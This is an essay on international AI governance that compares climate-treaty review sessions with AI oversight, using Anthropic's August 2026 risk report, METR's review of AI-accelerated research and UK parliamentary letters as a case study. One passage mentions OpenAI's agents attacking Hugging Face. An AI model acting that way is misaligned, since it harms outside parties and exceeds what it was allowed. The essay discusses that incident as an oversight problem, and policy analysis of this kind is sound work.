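The UN General Assembly established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all governments, in resolution 79/325. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its purposes are to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and hold open discussions on how to govern AI (United Nations, 2026).

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants at the Dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. More than 1,000 organisations from outside government also took part. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Dialogue as giving "every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

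The first day shows how little time there was to question anyone. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* began with an opening ceremony and an hour on the first annual report of a UN scientific panel. Governments then had a two-hour plenary on making the benefits of AI available to all, which would have given each of the 163 delegations about 44 seconds. Companies, campaigners and other groups had an hour on the same theme, and parallel discussions on topics such as the gap between rich and poor countries filled the afternoon.

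There is no sign that governments questioned one another about their own conduct. Published accounts describe speeches and general debate, though a delegate may well have asked another country a question during the thematic discussions. Governments had also not submitted national reports to ask about. The only report on the programme was the scientific panel's, which, like the Global Stocktake, does not examine countries one by one.

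The co-chairs' summary records the main discussions and the points where views were converging, such as the need for more computing power and skills in developing countries. These subjects probably matter more to many of the governments present than how an American company tests its models. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when countries have fewer and fewer places to cooperate. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

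### Which links exist

The table compares each of the AI arrangements with the climate chain of report, expert review and questions from other governments.

| Arrangement | Who reports, to whom and how often | Is the report public? | Expert review | Who may ask questions | Do governments answer one another in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate (FMCP) | Governments, to the UNFCCC, every two years | Yes | Yes, by experts whom governments nominate | Any Party | Yes |
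| Hiroshima framework | Organisations that volunteer, to the OECD; yearly updates invited | Yes | No | No procedure for questions | No |
| Companies' frameworks and risk reports | Some large developers, to the public, mostly on their own timetable | Yes, with redactions | Sometimes, by evaluators the company accepts | Those evaluators, on agreed terms | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Model providers, to the Commission; every six months for signatories' most capable models | Mostly not | The Commission may evaluate a model or appoint experts | The Commission | No |
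| UN Global Dialogue | No national reports | – | None of individual countries | Open discussion among governments and others | No sign of it |

Among AI companies' reports, Anthropic's risk reports have come closest to going through the UNFCCC process, since METR has reviewed parts of them and put detailed questions to the company. However, there is no later step in which governments question the company. The European Commission can require an answer but has no duty to share it. Nearly every government is represented at the UN, but they have no AI reports to discuss there.

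Another difference is that AI companies, not governments, write the risk reports. China could answer Canada about coal because China had written the report and controlled the policy. If Canada asked the United States about one of Anthropic's risk reports, the American delegate could truthfully reply that the government had not written it. Canada could still expect the delegate to answer for what the government itself had done about the risk, such as running tests or making rules, but no government yet has to submit a regular international report on that.

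## What would a question-and-answer session on AI add?

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a good test case because METR and a committee of the British Parliament have both questioned the company about one claim in it. A session between governments would be worth holding only if it produced answers that METR and the committee could not get.

### One claim in the August report

The claim concerns how much Anthropic's AI models speed up the company's own research. If AI helps to build better AI, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, and governments would have less time to respond. Anthropic has therefore set a threshold, which Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects improvement in its models' overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed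 much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

Anthropic said in its public report that the speed-up from AI was considerable but less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was a factor of just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

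A measurement of 1.97 is practically two, but because two is the threshold, the public wording implied that Anthropic was still below it when the company itself wasn't certain. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. In an amended stock-market filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

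METR also estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because of Anthropic's redactions.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that he wanted a reason for each redaction if the company refused. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), giving one general reason, that the material was commercially sensitive and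 could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

Byrne got no new evidence, but he got two useful statements from Anthropic. It broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, and it concedes that others will struggle to check them.

### Three questions another government could ask

| Question | Who would answer | What they could withhold |
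|---|---|---|
| To the United States and Anthropic: in July, how likely did Anthropic think it was that it had crossed its threshold, and why did it not tell the public? | The Anthropic executive responsible for the risk report, sitting with the American delegation | Training methods, test scores and details of unreleased models |
| To the United States: has anyone in your government read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, and what have you done about it? | An American official | The evidence itself and any intelligence, but not whether somebody had read it |
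| To every country with a leading developer: what must a company tell you before it uses a new model to help build the next one? | An official from each government | The names and dates of unreleased models, but not the rule |

The first question would probably add the least, because METR has already established how the two versions differed. METR had 11 weeks and access to internal data, while a diplomat would have a few minutes. An executive could still explain why the company chose the more reassuring wording, which neither METR's review nor White's letter appears to settle.

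The second question matters more because outsiders can rarely find out what governments ask one another about AI. In November, David Reed, a British MP, asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to his American counterparts about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model, or about proposals to let the US government halt AI development. The reply, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), describes regular engagement with the United States and a discussion of AI safety among G7 foreign ministers, but doesn't answer either part of the question. Reed would not have needed to ask if a British delegate had raised these subjects with an American one in public.

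American officials can question Anthropic directly. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, demanded testimony from the company's executives in October. Other governments gain no right to question the company this way, but at a session they could ask an American delegate what the US government had learned.

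Governments could answer the third question without revealing company secrets, and they could compare their answers. The British answer would be uncomfortable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) finds that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI, no statutory power to get access to models, and no mandatory incident reporting. British law therefore seems not to require a company to tell the government anything before it uses a new model to help develop the next one.

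A session would therefore add little to what METR found about the models. It could add a public account of what governments know about the speed-up and what they are doing about it. No such session has taken place, so this is an inference, but the climate sessions were also most useful when governments asked about policy rather than data.

### How AI differs from climate

Companies have most of the information about AI, so each country would need to bring the developers based there to a session. Other governments have little power to summon them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the leading models come from firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

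Whom the companies send also matters. When four of them answered questions from Byrne's committee on 13 October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta sent senior policy staff and Google DeepMind sent a senior director, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The four shared one hour, or 15 minutes each, about as long as a country gets at the FMCP. A head of policy can explain a company's position but may not know how its researchers arrived at an estimate of just under two.

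AI has no equivalent of the tonne of CO2, either. Even for the research speed-up alone, there are several measures that don't match. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about task difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the August report compared the speed of research with and without AI help.

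These numbers are easy to confuse. AP (2026) summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the estimate covers well-specified tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is also getting harder as models improve. One reason is that tests run out of questions that are hard enough for the models. Anthropic's best task-based tests have reached that point, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report for security specialists. Governments disagreed about developed countries' efforts even though they had a common unit for emissions, so an AI session should not try to rank anyone.

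Secrecy is a harder problem. Canada gains no advantage from learning how China counts its emissions, but another developer could gain one from learning how Anthropic trains its models, and that developer's government might attend the session. The most important evidence also tends to be the most secret. When an earlier Anthropic model improved unusually fast, the company attributed the gains to human researchers rather than AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic calling this explanation its most direct evidence but also the part "we are least able to substantiate publicly".

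The climate sessions also happen late. In June 2026, governments were still discussing reports due 18 months earlier, in December 2024. With the same delay, they would discuss Anthropic's August report in February 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 only six weeks before METR's figure of about two. Newer internal models account for part of the change, so a session limited to models already on sale would be out of date even if governments held it promptly.

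Governments could move much faster on AI than they do on climate. METR published its review 12 weeks after the risk report. If governments had sent written questions in the meantime, they could have met in mid-December 2026, four months after the report came out.

An AI session could give each country far more time than the FMCP does, because few states host leading developers. Ten states sharing three six-hour days would have 108 minutes each, compared with just over 19 at the FMCP in June 2026. At five minutes per exchange, 108 minutes allows about 20 questions, including second and third questions on the same point. Dividing the time equally wouldn't make much sense, though. If the United States and China had three hours each, the other eight countries would still have 90 minutes each.

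### Rules that the climate record suggests

The weaknesses of the climate sessions suggest six rules for an AI session. All six are inferences, because nobody has tried them on AI.

**A standard to be judged against.** The most probing climate questions compared a government's goal with its own figures. Countries have no NDCs for AI, but host governments could file the thresholds their developers have set and what the law requires when a company crosses one. They should also have to explain any changes to these. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since its previous report. Another government could ask whether Anthropic would already have crossed the old threshold.

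**A right of follow-up.** The FMCP has no second written round, and in the room one country's follow-up takes time from the others. At an AI session, the questioner should get a second question straight after the answer and a third in writing within a week. Byrne's correspondence shows why this helps. Anthropic had refused his earlier request because publication could help its competitors. In a reply under the same title, Byrne (2026) asked instead for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that commercial sensitivity did not rule that out, so Anthropic will need a different reason if it refuses again.

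**An AI session could list each question as answered, partly answered or withheld, with the reason given.** The UNFCCC counted the questions left unanswered for lack of time in June 2026, but not the ones that countries avoided. The government that asked the question should choose the label, because the United States and China would probably not tolerate a secretariat that graded their answers. Byrne's committee plans something similar for its own inquiry, in which it will "revisit unanswered questions" and keep track of commitments (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

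No developing country sent a written question to any of the first three FMCP sessions. Asking questions about AI would be harder, since the August report is 186 pages long and few foreign ministries employ anyone who could find its weak points. A small shared team of technical advisers could read the reports and draft questions for any government that wanted them. The organisers should also pay for interpretation, which the climate sessions lack.

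**Questions from outside experts.** Observers can't speak at the FMCP, although campaigners prepared better questions than many governments did. Byrne's committee used outsiders well. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence for an hour, and the MPs then put it to the companies. Specialists also notice things a diplomat would miss. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the arithmetic behind Anthropic's thinking. Its guess is that making researchers' work five times faster would double the overall pace of progress, whereas Anthropic's reasoning seemed to imply that doubling would take a much larger speedup. It calls for Anthropic to publish its modelling or let third parties review it. Experts could have the last 27 of each country's 108 minutes, a quarter of the total.

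A government should be able to call an international session within about a month of a serious AI incident. New Zealand dropped its plan to price farm emissions in October 2025 and did not explain this in the FMCP until May 2026, which would be too long a wait after such an incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and on 4 September the chair of another Commons committee, Chi Onwurah, gave the British AI minister two weeks to answer questions about it. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asks which reporting requirements apply to such incidents and whether they are adequate. An international session should cover the same questions, but it depends on other governments hearing about the incident. The Strategic Foresight Group has proposed incident reporting within 72 hours, according to the Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils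 AI Report* (2026).

### Would this fit the agreements governments are discussing?

Several governments want an international agreement on AI safety, but their plans rely mainly on testing and reporting rather than questions from other governments. In September, more than 20 leaders called for mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has talked to his counterparts about an AI safety organisation (The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026)).

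Britain's plan has the nearest date, 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement that year, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

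Questions between governments would be easy to add to any of these plans, because incident reports and safety checks would give delegates something specific to ask about. The G20 is probably the best place for a trial, as both the United States and China are members. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. If governments adopted them, questioners could use a common standard instead of relying on thresholds that companies write for themselves.

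### Objections

An executive who answers live could give away a secret, either in one answer or through several that are harmless on their own. Organisers can reduce the risk by requiring the main questions in writing beforehand. Byrne's committee did part of this when it published sample questions three weeks before its October hearing (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026)). The executive could also decline to answer, though even a refusal can reveal something. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without disclosing what they covered, so the record of unanswered questions would sometimes have to be vague. Governments should leave the technical details to evaluators and ask about decisions, dates and rules.

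The session could also become an empty ritual. In the older climate sessions, governments complimented one another at length, and there is no documented case of a question changing a national policy. The minister's reply to Reed suggests that governments would be just as good at avoiding questions about AI. Follow-up questions and a list of withheld answers would make evasion more visible, but they couldn't prevent it. To avoid prolonging an empty ritual, governments could agree in advance to end the sessions if, for example, most of the difficult questions are still on the withheld list after two years.

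The absence of the main powers is the most serious objection. The United States dropped out of the FMCP when it left the Paris Agreement, and the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) gives little reason for optimism about AI. Without those two countries, delegates would mostly question governments that have no leading developer. American companies might still come, as four did in Westminster, and governments could publish their questions to the absent countries, but neither is a good substitute for questioning an American or Chinese official. China did eventually accept questions about its climate policy, but its turn in Bonn came more than 16 years after the Copenhagen dispute, and AI is moving too fast for governments to wait that long.

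Finally, the public might assume that somebody was in control because governments had asked questions. The UNFCCC's congratulations to countries for "successfully undergoing" the FMCP are an example to avoid. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is more careful about Britain's AI Security Institute, pointing out that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents or action when the institute and a company disagree. The organisers of an AI session should be equally blunt about what governments were not shown. A government might also use the session as an excuse to delay legislation. But the session could instead encourage legislation, since a minister who has to admit in public that companies need not tell the government anything may find it harder to leave the law as it is.

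### Would better written reports be enough?

Governments could get much of the benefit more cheaply in writing. Companies would publish their best estimates with uncertainty ranges, and independent experts would review the reports. Governments would send questions and one round of follow-ups, and everyone could read the answers.

In the Anthropic case, the first step alone would have solved the original problem. The company could have told the public what it told METR, that its central estimate was just below two and the true figure might be higher, without revealing anything about how to train a model.

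Experts' written reviews have also found faults that governments would probably have missed. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it had a small sample and was poorly framed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

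Letters can also be faster than the FMCP's written round, which takes about two months. Within a week of his first letter, Byrne had received an answer and replied to it.

A meeting does have advantages. At the FMCP, more governments ask questions aloud than in writing, and the spoken questions seem to be more about policy. A senior politician may also say more in person than officials would write for him. On 30 November, Byrne asked Burnham about AI systems that help to improve AI. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that the prime minister read out part of a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, reporting evidence that AI was speeding up AI development, and said he would publish the letter that afternoon. He might have published it anyway, but the written reply to Reed three days later contained nothing as informative.

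The written version is the better place to start because it costs little, carries less risk of leaks and does not depend on the United States and China agreeing to meet. A meeting would be worth adding after a serious incident, and also for the governments that host leading developers if at least one of those two countries takes part.
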